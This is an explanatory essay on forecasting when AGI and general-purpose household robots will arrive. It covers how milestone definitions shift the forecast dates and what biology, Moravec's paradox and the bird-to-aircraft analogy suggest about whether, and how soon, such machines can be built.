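# Forecasting when general-purpose robots and AI will arrive, and what living organisms can tell us

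## What is being forecast, and how the definition changes the date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work, from bookkeeping and programming to legal argument and scientific research. A general-purpose robot can do many different physical tasks, including new ones, in places that nobody prepared for it. Unlike a welding arm that repeats one movement in a car factory, it could, for example, enter a stranger's house, clean the kitchen and then learn to mend the fence. Governments, investors and research laboratories make plans that depend on when AGI and general-purpose robots will arrive, and a small field of research has developed to estimate the dates.

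A forecast of this kind spreads probability over many years. Its median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened, and the width of the spread shows how unsure the forecaster is. In 2025 the users of Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, put the median for a reliable general household robot at August 2032, with the middle half of the probability between April 2029 and June 2038. (The figures appear beside a narrower question, Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024).) The range stretches further after the median than before it because there is a limit to how early the event can happen but not to how late.

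Some median forecasts depend on a condition that headlines leave out. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reported that an expert panel's median date for AGI was 2050, but that date assumes AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The panel's answers therefore imply roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), and a 50% chance only some years later.

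The evidence behind such numbers comes from four places. Biology supplies existence proofs, which are examples showing that something is possible. People already do the cognitive work, and animals already find their way through unfamiliar terrain. Biology also supplies biological anchors, quantities such as the brain's computation that forecasters use to estimate what an AI will need. Forecasters can also extend trends, such as the growth in computing power used to train AI. They can use a reference class, a set of similar past cases, as when they judge humanoid robots by how long self-driving cars took. Expert judgment comes from surveys, forecasting platforms and prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed most of these methods for the research organization RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, which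 language models largely drafted and the researchers checked. They judged the field immature, partly because too few forecasts have reached their dates to show whose judgment is sound.

### Choosing a milestone that someone can check

In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said it had arrived. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) that neither man named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. There is no generally accepted test for AGI.

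AGI is hard to define partly because the term mixes breadth with skill. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were broad but barely articulate. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* describes how Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced in 2023 that AGI was already here. They based this on breadth, since language models could do things that nobody had trained them to do. Joscha Bach, who researched AGI before companies took up the word, still disagrees, and more test scores for Astra would not settle the argument, because Bach thinks a truly intelligent system should not need to read the entire internet first.

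Sarma and colleagues list about eight definitions in use. OpenAI's founding charter refers to outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Another definition, drawing on psychological testing, divides human cognition into ten domains and gives each model a percentage score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. "Transformative AI" means AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, with no comparison to human abilities. A forecaster could give these three targets dates decades apart without contradiction.

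Wording can change a forecast date even when the targets look nearly identical. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that can do every task better or more cheaply than people, and 2116 for the automation of every occupation. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of such forecasts, describes the 69-year gap as hard to explain, because an occupation consists of tasks. The respondents may have imagined jobs, such as the priesthood, that people would keep for themselves, or they may not have thought the questions through. Either way, much of the gap probably doesn't reflect what the researchers believe about machines.

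The date also depends on which stage of the technology is being forecast. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between a capability first existing, probably inside the company that built it, its spread into widely used products, and its measurable effects on productivity, jobs or security. Electricity took two to four decades to get from early adoption in American factories to gains across the manufacturing sector. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, so the lag for software may be much shorter. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs before 2045 could both be right. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks adds an earlier stage, allowing ten to twenty years just for a new research idea to become a solid laboratory demonstration. He blames many bad predictions on people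 who confuse that time scale with later ones.

### Three milestones side by side

The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI covers office work and its equivalents. For physical work, a common target is a robot that runs a household unaided. In Patel's *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the robotics company Physical Intelligence, described such a robot. The owner tells it once that dinner is at six, that laundry day is Saturday and that it should check the shopping list every Monday, and it carries on for six months or a year. That description is not precise enough to settle a bet, but a question on the prediction market Manifold, *Will a reliable and general household robot be developed before January 1st, 2030?*, sets written conditions for something close to it. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), a researcher at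 the AI evaluation group METR, proposed the broadest forecasting target, which is a population of AIs, together with their chips, factories and robots, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human died.

| | AGI (Forecasting Research Institute) | Household robot (Manifold question) | Self-sufficient AI (Cotra) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | At least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | At least five kinds of chore, from a list of cleaning, laundry, dishes, cooking, plants and pets | Everything it takes to run, repair and copy the AIs, including mining and chipmaking |
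| Standard | Better than a 90th-percentile professional of 2025 | As good as most people, in at most five times their average time, with at most 5% failures | Good enough for the population to keep growing |
| Cost | At most five times the equivalent human labor | No limit | No limit in money |
| Deployment | Commercially available | Independent evidence from real homes; no need for a public sale | In place along the whole supply chain |
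| Who decides | A majority of the institute's panel | The question's author | Nobody named |

An AI could meet the institute's definition even if no robot could make a bed, because the definition excludes nursing, plumbing and farm work. But it covers "every" office job "across all sectors", so a single profession that AI could not yet do would delay the date. The cost limit is loose. If an employee does a job for $100, an AI that does it for $500 still qualifies, though few employers would use it. This AGI could therefore exist for some time with little effect on employment.

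The condition of commercial availability matters more than it used to. Around the time of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI announced that an internal model more capable than Astra had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. That model does not count toward this milestone until customers can buy it. The panelists were also forecasting a vote, the year in which more than half of them would agree that AGI exists. Someone who expects the technology in 2040 and expects colleagues to take five years to agree that it has arrived should answer 2045. A footnote in the institute's own summary sets a higher bar for skill, requiring AI to beat the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, but it sets no limit on cost.

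For the household robot, the forecast date depends mostly on how reliable the robot must be. If a family gives it five chores a day and it fails at 5% of them, a person will have to step in about once every four days, or some 45 times in six months. If the failures are independent, the chance of a week without one is 0.95^35, or about 17%. A robot could therefore satisfy the Manifold question and still fall well short of the machine Levine described, which its owner more or less forgets about. The date also depends heavily on the scope of the robot's work. Levine gave a median of five years for a robot that runs the house, but hoped for one or two years for a robot that does a single useful job well.

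The Manifold question also has no price limit. One trader pointed out that a laboratory robot that costs a million dollars to run might exist long before anyone could afford one, and others argued over whether "user satisfaction" implies a sale or a lease. Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot…* sets a ceiling of $20,000 and requires the robot to learn new tasks from video, but not to do the housework reliably. Forecasters there gave it 74%, while the Manifold traders gave their household robot 49% by the same deadline. For a robot on public sale that can safely change a baby's diaper, the Metaculus estimate was July 2041, nine years after the general household robot. Different groups made these forecasts, and some were tiny (18 forecasters for the diaper question), so the gaps are only a rough guide to the effect of the wording.

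Speed is a smaller obstacle. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that robots are three to ten times slower than people, but notes that this hardly matters if the robot works while the owner is out. It regards transfer, a robot's ability to handle objects, places or tasks it was not trained on, as the main bottleneck. Most demonstrations show a robot that engineers have tuned for one task in one setting. The Manifold question addresses this by requiring a variety of homes, with pets, stairs and different floors.

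Self-sufficient AI requires all of this and much more. The AIs would have to operate robots that keep the power stations running and repair the buildings that house their chips. They could multiply at first by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. Once those gains ran out, they would need to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centers and power plants. The definition sets no error rate and doesn't need one, because a fault that the robots couldn't repair would eventually stop the growth.

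Whether an AI population could survive without people depends on deployment as well as ability. Suppose AI could run every power station but people still did the job. If the people vanished, no robots would be in place to take over, and the AI population would probably fail. Cotra, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, counts this as an advantage of the milestone. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work almost as soon as they can, and anyone who expects them to take longer has a real disagreement with her about the future.

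The milestone's weakness is that nobody can run the test. Cotra herself expects a murky period in which robots do most of the work and no one knows whether the few remaining people are replaceable. It would be easier to track how many people the existing AIs need to keep them going. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee discuss how that number might shrink from its current level, which Cotra guesses is tens of millions. Lee puts full self-sufficiency decades later than she does, but thinks a version in which AI makes the decisions and people with cameras and earpieces do the physical work could be possible ten or more years before full self-sufficiency.

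### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

A milestone's exact definition matters more when the milestone seems near. In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that for someone whose median forecast is a few years away, changing the definition can easily double or triple the wait. She offers three thresholds that apply to any sector of the economy, all based on a thought experiment about what would happen to output if the people were removed.

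Her example is farming, where tractors, seed drills and combine harvesters have multiplied what a farmer can grow. Without them, yields would probably fall by well over 90%. Yet if nobody could do any farm work, output would fall by 100%, just as it would have in the year 1000. The two losses add up to far more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other. So we can learn almost nothing about how well AI would perform alone from how much it boosts a company's output.

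*T* is what people and machines produce together, *M* is what the machines would produce alone, and *H* is what the people would produce alone.

- Adequacy is the first point at which *M* is greater than zero. Unaided machines limp along, at a catastrophic loss of output, but they do produce something.
- Parity is the first point at which *M* is greater than *H*, so that removing the machines would hurt more than removing the people.
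- Supremacy is the first point at which *M* is greater than *T*. People have become a hindrance.

Machines have reached supremacy in chess. A person paired with a chess computer can draw against another computer by deferring to the machine on every move, but the person contributes nothing. In farming, if *T* is 100, *H* is under 10 and *M* is still zero.

The farming numbers also show that parity can be a low bar. Where people depend heavily on their machines, *H* is small, so driverless farm equipment would reach parity by bringing in just 11% of today's harvest. Cotra's earlier definition of "full automation" of AI research was much stricter. It required that a leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its speed, which puts *M* above 75. The drawback of adequacy is that it would be easy to miss, because no company would hand its research over to AIs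 as soon as they could barely do it.

Cotra applies the thresholds separately to AI research and to AI production, meaning the chain of mines, chip factories and power plants. Adequacy in production comes close to self-sufficient AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's AGI has no fixed place on the scale, because it is defined by comparing an AI with one professional at a time, without removing the people. An AI could beat nearly every professional at 90% of the tasks in a sector, but *M* would still be zero if the other 10% included a step needed for every product.

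### Reading a published date

Before setting one forecast against another, it is worth looking for the answers to these questions in the small print:

- Which tasks count? Physical work may be in or out, and "most," "90%" and "every" can lie decades apart.
- How reliable must the machine be, and for how long must it work without help?
- What may it cost, compared with a person who does the same job?
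- In how many places must it work: one laboratory, any home, or a whole industry?
- Who decides that it has happened, and does the date assume that it will happen at all?

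## What living organisms show about whether such machines can be built

Any forecast of when a robot will run a household assumes that such a robot is possible. People usually believe it is because humans already run households. As Brooks (1990) wrote in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, human beings are "an existence proof of the possibility of intelligent entities", and many animals are intelligent to some degree.

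Brooks was building robots modeled loosely on simple animals. One of them, Herbert, wandered around offices at MIT and collected empty soda cans from people's desks. No central program coordinated its parts. When the sensors on its wheels showed that it had stopped moving, its arm began to search for a can, and its hand closed on whatever came between the fingers. Critics kept naming harder tasks that such robots couldn't do. Brooks replied that an elephant can't play chess either, but its intelligence is still worth studying.

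### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the existence-proof argument has five steps:

1. People and animals are physical systems, subject to the same laws as everything else.
2. They have flexible intelligence and dexterity.
3. So the laws of physics allow a physical system to have these abilities.
4. Engineers can build something that performs the same functions, in the same materials or in others.
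5. So machines can have flexible intelligence and dexterity.

Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2, but step 4 is a further premise about what engineers can do. Something can be physically possible even though nobody can build it, as is the case with stars.

Step 4 is easiest to accept for a machine made of the same materials as an animal, because cells and proteins are known to work. Animals are weaker evidence for a machine of steel, silicon and plastic, which is further from anything in nature. For much cognitive work, the best support for step 4 now comes from existing machines, since language models write computer programs and legal arguments on chips that have little in common with neurons. The argument from biology matters most for what machines still do badly, such as handling unfamiliar objects.

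*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) disputes step 2, arguing that human intelligence isn't general at all. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, had argued that a brain can learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. The paper replies that real brains have finite memory, time and attention, so people can handle only a small fraction of the possible problems and don't notice the rest. This objection hardly affects the milestones in most forecasts, because AGI and household robots only have to match people. But it's a good reason not to cite humans as proof that machines could go far beyond human ability.

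Brooks himself later raised a doubt that bears on step 1. In *The relationship between matter and life*, Brooks (2001) observed that computer models of living things never worked as well as the originals, although models of fluids, planets and nuclear explosions worked very well. The models of living things might have a few wrong settings, too little complexity or too little computing power, or they might lack something that nobody had yet imagined. For example, if a programmer simulates bouncing balls but leaves out mass, the balls fall correctly and the mistake shows up only when they collide.

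The missing element could be an unknown property of living matter. The physicist Roger Penrose has linked consciousness to quantum effects inside nerve cells. It could also be a piece of mathematics. Scientists who had never heard of computation could poke electrodes into a working computer for years without understanding it, and Brooks thought biologists might be in a similar position.

The history of computer vision since then suggests that general object recognition did not depend on a new principle, though Brooks had said it might. He thought it unlikely that a few changed settings, such as five layers of artificial neurons instead of three, would help much. In 2012 a network with eight layers won the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and most of the later improvement came from larger networks, more data and more computing power. A missing principle may still matter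 for other abilities. Even if Penrose is right, only ordinary computers would be ruled out, since engineers might build a device that uses the same quantum effects.

### From brains to computers

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, accept that brains are physical but deny that a computer could match one. They argue that computers run algorithms, that an algorithm implements a mathematical model, and that nobody can obtain an adequate model of a human being in a changing natural and social environment. They conclude that no computer will reproduce what human beings do.

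Their opponents often reply that a universal computer can simulate any finite physical system. But someone would have to supply the equations and starting conditions, and for a brain that would mean describing the quantum state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles, along with the surroundings that constantly affect them. This seems a sound objection to copying a brain particle by particle, but AI developers train a network until it performs a task, without first modeling the person who performs it.

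Landgrebe and Smith have a second argument, which also applies to training. It rests on non-ergodic processes, in which the average for a single case over a long time differs from the average across many cases at once. They borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average across all players grows by 5% a round, because a few lucky ones become very rich. The typical player loses about 5% a round, so $100 shrinks to about 52 cents after 100 rounds. They argue that in human life the patterns themselves also keep changing. A trained system is reliable only when new situations resemble its training data, so high scores on past data don't guarantee that it will work in the future.

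But brains face the same changing world. People also learn from a limited sample of the past, and Landgrebe and Smith agree that people respond well to situations they haven't prepared for. So at least some physical systems that learn can cope with a non-ergodic world. To rule out computers, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that the brain copes by some means that a computer can't use, which is the point in dispute.

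They also predict that AI will fail on sequences of text that are absent from its training material. Some of their own evidence counts against this. They report that leading models scored roughly 23% on the programming test SWE-bench Pro when it came out. The test uses private code to keep its answers out of the training data. The score is low, but models that could do nothing with unfamiliar material would have scored close to zero. Landgrebe and Smith could fairly answer that software follows fixed rules, unlike a stranger's kitchen. Robots in unfamiliar homes are therefore a better test of their view than exams are.

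A different objection comes from the theory of computation. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, by van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, offers a proof that producing human-like AI by learning from examples is intractable, meaning the work required grows unmanageably fast as the problem gets larger. *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024) disputes the proof and restates the problem it concerns. The learner receives pairs of situations and behaviors drawn from some distribution *D*, and must find a program no longer than *K* that picks a suitable behavior more often than chance would. The required margin over chance can be small, but it mustn't shrink too quickly as the situations get longer. The proof shows that anyone who could solve this problem efficiently could also solve another problem known to be intractable.

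The weak point is that the problem allows *D* to be any distribution, while human behavior is one particular distribution with a great deal of structure. A problem can be intractable in general but manageable in the cases that matter. For example, finding the shortest route through a large number of addresses is a standard hard problem, yet delivery companies routinely plan good routes. To apply the theorem to AI, someone would need to show that human behavior is among the hard cases.

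The best-known philosophical objection is the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English instructions for matching Chinese symbols. His answers convince people outside that he understands the language, but he doesn't. On this view, running a program can never be enough for understanding, even if the room is inside a robot and the symbols come from its camera and control its limbs. The argument matters a great deal for whether an AI has a mind but little for forecasts of AGI or household robots, because the man's answers are correct. A robot that cooks dinner without understanding the task would still meet the definition of a household robot.

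### Possible, possible within limits, and soon

People draw three conclusions from living organisms: that a machine with their abilities is possible, that it's possible within certain limits, and that it will come soon. If step 4 holds, biology supports the first. It also somewhat supports the second, because an organism shows how few resources its abilities can require.

An adult who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day runs on about 97 watts on average. The brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and uses about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of the total. Someone who is awake 14 hours a day has had about 92,000 hours of experience by age 18. So human-level ability is physically possible without a power station or a thousand years of practice. Brooks expected Attila, a six-legged robot that his laboratory was building in 1990, to walk for about 30 minutes on its batteries and then recharge from the sun for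 four and a half hours.

These figures describe living organisms, and nobody has shown that a machine made of silicon and motors can match all of them at once. The 92,000 hours are also only part of what the learning required, because evolution had already shaped the baby's brain over a very long time.

An engineer may not need to stay within these limits. A human brain ten times as large would use ten times the energy and make birth harder, and a childhood ten times as long would give predators more chances. Natural selection therefore favors designs that need less energy and time, even where a more wasteful design would work just as well. Kokotajlo makes this point at length in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*. A household robot, by contrast, can recharge from a socket and do much of its computing in a distant data center.

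Biology gives no support to the third conclusion, that such machines will come soon. Birds showed that flight was possible just as clearly in ancient Greece as in 1900, so their existence couldn't help anyone predict the decade in which people would build aeroplanes. Physicists worked out in the late 1930s that nuclear fusion powers the Sun, but nearly ninety years later no commercial power station runs on it. Forecasters who agree about the biology can still disagree widely about dates. Cotra and Lee were both talking about replacing human bodies, which plainly work, but she thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, while his median is 50 years and he gives it a 10% to 20% chance of never arriving.

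### Birds and aircraft

Flight is the favorite precedent for step 4, because people achieved it without copying birds. A Boeing 747 weighs nearly 400 tonnes at takeoff and cruises at around 900 kilometers an hour without feathers or flapping wings. *Planes are still decades away from displacing most bird jobs* satirizes judging aircraft by how well they imitate birds. Its complaints include that planes can't match a cuckoo chick and that a hummingbird stays steady in winds that would destroy any plane, though passengers have never needed either ability.

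The same comparison also shows how much engineers left out. Lee argues that people are nowhere close to being able to build "a literal bird", with a bird's energy efficiency and its ability to land on a branch. No one has shown that they can build a machine with both, though roboticists have made drones and flapping machines that can perch on a branch.

Whether flying animals are more energy efficient than flying machines depends on how we measure efficiency. *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (AI Impacts, 2020) compared two animals with ten machines. On one kilojoule of energy, a monarch butterfly flies about 350 kilometers, a wandering albatross 240 meters and a 747 about two millimeters. This measure favors light fliers, and the order changes if weight counts too. One joule moves a kilogram of albatross 2.2 meters, a kilogram of 747 about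 0.6 meters and a kilogram of butterfly about 0.2 meters.

In the first version of this comparison, AI Impacts reported that the best animal beat the best machine by a factor of two to eight once weight was included. In 2022 the group added the Airbus Zephyr S, a solar-powered drone, which scored about 50 times higher than the albatross and reversed the result. The Zephyr's score is hard to believe. In level flight, this measure multiplied by the strength of gravity (9.8) equals an aircraft's lift-to-drag ratio times the efficiency of its power system. The result is about 6 for the 747, which is reasonable, but nearly 1,100 for the Zephyr, when even the best gliders have a lift-to-drag ratio of only about 70. AI Impacts left out the energy that flyers pick up on the way, such as the Zephyr's sunlight, which may explain its score. The albatross also benefits from this omission, because it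 takes energy from the wind. The table therefore doesn't show whether engineers have overtaken birds.

Kokotajlo uses flight to argue about timing, which takes more than the existence proof. In the late 1800s, birds seemed as baffling as brains do now. People watched buzzards soar from horizon to horizon without flapping, and few of them realized that air can rise. A skeptic could have listed a dozen such mysteries and concluded that flying machines were far away. Kokotajlo thinks the timing depended instead on how much power an engine produced for its weight. In figures his research assistant collected for historical engines, this ratio rose over the decades, and powered flight arrived at about the time it matched that of bird muscle. On this account, the Wright brothers' insights and experiments determined who flew first but had little effect on which decade it happened in.

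More engine power helps because it makes a working design easier to find. With an engine 100 times as powerful for its weight, a crude craft with a rotor at each end would fly. A bad design would still fail, and Kokotajlo concedes that Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would not have flown even with such an engine. For AI, he proposes the size of the neural network and the length of its training as the equivalents of engine power.

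Flight is a single case, and we already know it succeeded. Kokotajlo calls it weak evidence and would like to see a study of other attempts to build something with an obvious biological counterpart. Fusion is a warning against choosing only the precedents that worked, though it is not a biological case. Nobody has yet identified a measure for robot bodies that is as useful as engine power was for flight. Cotra says she would want to see a graph of how quickly robot hands are improving, along with the production rate of humanoid robots.

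### Hands, healing and decades of service

A more useful part of Kokotajlo's essay is his test for arguments that AI is far off because brains have some property we can't reproduce. Such an argument works only if the machine needs the property and engineers won't find a way to get it soon after overcoming the other main obstacles. He thinks learning from little data is a serious candidate for such a property. An AI that needed far more practice than a person to learn to run a company would make expensive mistakes, and its skills might be out of date by the time it had learned them. But he suspects that in 1895 someone could have argued just as persuasively that aircraft were far off because of birds' energy efficiency or steering. It turned out that aircraft didn't need a bird's efficiency and that steering wasn't so difficult.

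Lee suspects that human hands may always be better than robots at some tasks because hands rely on a different technology from steel and plastic. He points out that a cut finger heals and that a person can work for hours at a time over 10, 20 or 30 years, whereas a prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days.

Healing itself probably fails the first half of Kokotajlo's test. Aircraft don't heal, but airlines keep them flying for decades by replacing worn parts. A robot needs to stay in service at a reasonable cost, which is still demanding. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year for 30 years works 60,000 hours in total. A robot whose elbow motor wears out every 40 hours would need 1,500 repairs to do the same. Lee doubts that such a robot would be economically viable, although he accepts that an AI population needing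 only a thousand bodies could manage by constantly repairing them.

Whether a robot needs dexterous hands depends on the milestone. Lee points out that cheap, reliable robots with clumsy hands could still do most tasks if people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. That could work in a factory, but not in a stranger's house, where a robot has to handle whatever jars, buttons and shoelaces it finds. Hardware may also not be the main obstacle. Cotra leans toward thinking that today's humanoids have adequate bodies and inadequate brains, while Lee doubts that their hands are good enough, partly because the human hand has so many touch sensors.

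Some milestones also need longer battery life than others. A robot that runs for two hours could do the laundry, recharge and then wash the dishes. One that maintains power lines far from a socket would need to carry more energy or use it more sparingly. A power draw as low as the human body's 97 watts would help there.

### Building with biology instead

Cotra replies to Lee that if living tissue has advantages ordinary manufacturing can't match, AI might use something closer to living tissue instead of steel and motors. She imagines highly capable AI systems in a data center directing people and robots in laboratory research, which would eventually produce small, energy-efficient, partly biological machines that copy themselves. In Planned Obsolescence she goes further, suggesting that AIs might one day run inside microscopic machines similar to bacteria, built from common elements such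 as carbon and oxygen.

In one respect, living organisms are stronger evidence that we can build machines from living material than that we can build humanoid robots, even though the living machines sound more speculative. Bacteria already repair and copy themselves using ordinary materials, which no steel machine does. However, no natural bacterium runs an AI, and no natural colony builds whatever a designer asks for. Machines made from living material might also share the weaknesses of cells, which need water and nutrients and mostly die at temperatures that a metal arm would survive.

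The biological route also depends on AI that is far better at science than people are. It could make self-sufficient AI arrive sooner once such systems exist, but it gives no reason to expect a household robot before then. Lee thinks sufficiently smart AI would probably find a new approach, though developing it might take decades. Cotra expects much more intelligent systems to discover radically new technology faster than that. Neither has a comparable past case that would settle the question.

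## What evolution's history suggests about which abilities are hard

Living organisms show that flexible intelligence and dexterous bodies are possible, but they don't show which will be harder to build. Some roboticists have tried to answer this from the history of life, assuming that the longer an ability took to evolve, the harder it is to engineer. If they are right, a household robot will be harder to build than an artificial lawyer.

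### Brooks's timetable

Brooks listed the dates in his 1990 paper on elephants and chess. The gaps in the last column follow from his dates.

| Step | Years ago | Time until the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Single cells | 3.5 billion | 2.95 billion years |
| Fish and other vertebrates | 550 million | 300 million years |
| Mammals | 250 million | 232 million years |
| Immediate predecessors of the great apes | 18 million | 15.5 million years |
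| Humans in roughly their present form | 2.5 million | about 2.5 million years |
| Agriculture | 19,000 | about 14,000 years |
| Writing | under 5,000 | |

Some of these dates are outdated. Archaeologists now put the start of agriculture about 12,000 years ago, and our species is only about 300,000 years old. But the gaps between the dates still shrink dramatically.

Brooks concluded that problem solving, language, expert knowledge and reason are "all rather simple" once a creature can move around in a changing environment and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce. He judged sensing and moving "much harder" because they took most of evolutionary history to develop.

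Brooks rejected another reading of the same dates, in which symbols were the key invention and progress sped up once brains could use them. On that reading, AI researchers could skip the early stages and work on symbols directly. He objected that mobile robots that reasoned with symbols performed worse than robots like his, which connected sensors closely to motors. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, agreed that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but thought there was a limit to how far a creature without concepts could go.

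### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the best-known statement of the idea in 1988. He wrote that it is comparatively easy to make a computer play checkers or take an intelligence test as well as an adult, and difficult or impossible to give it a one-year-old's skills in perception and movement. This is now called Moravec's paradox, and it seems paradoxical because we judge difficulty by effort. Long division takes us effort, while we recognize a friend's face without trying.

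Moravec argued that the parts of the brain that handle seeing and moving are the result of about a billion years of natural selection, and work so well that we don't notice them. Abstract thought, which he called "the thinnest veneer of human thought", may be less than 100,000 years old. Selection has had little time to improve it, so a machine doesn't have to be very good to match us at it.

Moravec's favorite example was arithmetic. *The Universal Robot* describes how William Shanks spent several years calculating π by hand to 707 digits and got every digit after the 527th wrong. In 1989 a computer calculated more than a billion digits. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* explains the contrast by how the brain uses its neurons. When we do arithmetic, tens of billions of neurons built for vision and movement process only about one digit a second. If the brain could be rewired into 10 billion arithmetic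 circuits, each doing 100 calculations a second, it would outperform early computers a millionfold. So arithmetic seems hard to us mainly because our brains are badly arranged for it.

### Does time measure difficulty?

Most of the time in Brooks's table passed before any animal had eyes or muscles. Nervous systems are less than a billion years old, as Shulman and Bostrom (2012) note in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* Before then, cells were evolving chemistry that robots don't need because they run on electricity. Part of the delay may also have been because oxygen had to build up in the air first. A fairer comparison would start with the vertebrates and compare about 550 million years of seeing and moving with 2.5 million years of human thought, which is still a ratio of 220 to 1.

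But how long ago an ability appeared is different from how long it took to evolve. *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (Moravec, 1980) dates the first image-forming eyes among our ancestors to early fish, about 450 million years ago. Selection kept refining vision after that, but nobody knows how much of that refinement a useful robot needs.

Natural selection also favors intelligence only when it helps animals reproduce, and a bigger brain takes more of an animal's energy and time. Reasoning may have appeared late because its benefits rarely outweighed those demands, in which case its late arrival has little to do with how hard it is to build.

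Later abilities also reuse earlier ones. Human reasoning developed in the brain of an ape that could already learn, remember and use tools. The last 2.5 million years show what it took to extend that brain, which is little help to an engineer who has no such brain to start from. Writing and expert knowledge needed no new biology, so a baby born 10,000 years ago could have learned to read if someone had taught it.

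Years are a poor measure of how much searching evolution did. Shulman and Bostrom put the number of insects alive today at about 10^19 and the human population before agriculture at under 10 million, or roughly a trillion insects for each person. Insects also breed much faster. Measured in individuals instead of years, reasoning seems to have taken even less search. However, a population a trillion times larger doesn't evolve a trillion times as fast, because a useful mutation still needs many generations to spread. No one has a reliable way to convert either years or individuals into engineering difficulty.

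### What machines mastered first

The broad prediction has held up so far. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) thought that computers might soon automate most information work while people still did construction, cleaning and repair. Language models now write programs and hold long conversations. Between September and November 2026, AI also helped produce computer-checked results on the Navier–Stokes problem and a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. But robots still cannot reliably do housework unsupervised in a home that is new to them.

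The details fit less well. Sight is far older than language, so if older abilities were harder to automate, machines should have mastered language first. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, points out that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but matched people at picking out cats in photographs only in the 2010s. Fluent conversation took even longer, until the 2020s. Erdil makes a milder claim than the paradox, that a task's difficulty for people is at best weakly related to its difficulty for AI.

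Brooks was right about the order, but he was wrong that AI had to begin with bodies that sense and move. Language models learned from text, without sensors or limbs, so their developers skipped the early stages, though not with the hand-written symbols he criticized. People with bodies wrote that text, and the models may have picked up some of the results of the writers' physical experience.

The order may also have a much simpler cause than evolution. People have put trillions of words on the internet but have rarely recorded the forces in their fingers, and a computer can automatically check whether a proof is correct but not whether a kitchen is clean. If the obstacle is a lack of data, robots could improve quickly once companies collect enough of it, but more data may help less if movement is hard for the reasons Moravec gave.

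In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan rejects the paradox altogether. He writes that nobody has ever tested it empirically, that its evolutionary explanation is "highly dubious", and that it really describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on. Plenty of tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as alphabetizing ten names, and others are hard for both, such as predicting next year's share prices. Neither kind makes a memorable example, so people repeat the cases where humans and machines differ.

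### A test of perception

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) compared people and models on 20 kinds of elementary task. Its 544 questions, in groups of four close variants, include counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and naming the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. Each of 18 models attempted every question six times, and two AI judges classified the mistakes.

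Mistakes in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Extra reasoning barely helped with vision. When the researchers turned down the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its reliability fell by only 3 percentage points on vision tasks, compared with 42 on mathematical and rule-following tasks. Across a larger set of draft questions, people did best on vision and worst on mathematics and rule-following, while the models did the reverse.

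The 73% is probably weaker support for Moravec than it looks. Images appear in 58% of the questions, so even mistakes spread evenly across the test would have fallen mostly on questions with pictures. The six weakest models also gave about two-thirds of all the wrong answers. Vision was no longer the weak point for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which answered every variant correctly on every attempt in about 90% of the vision groups, against 89% for reasoning and language. An earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, scored 74% on vision.

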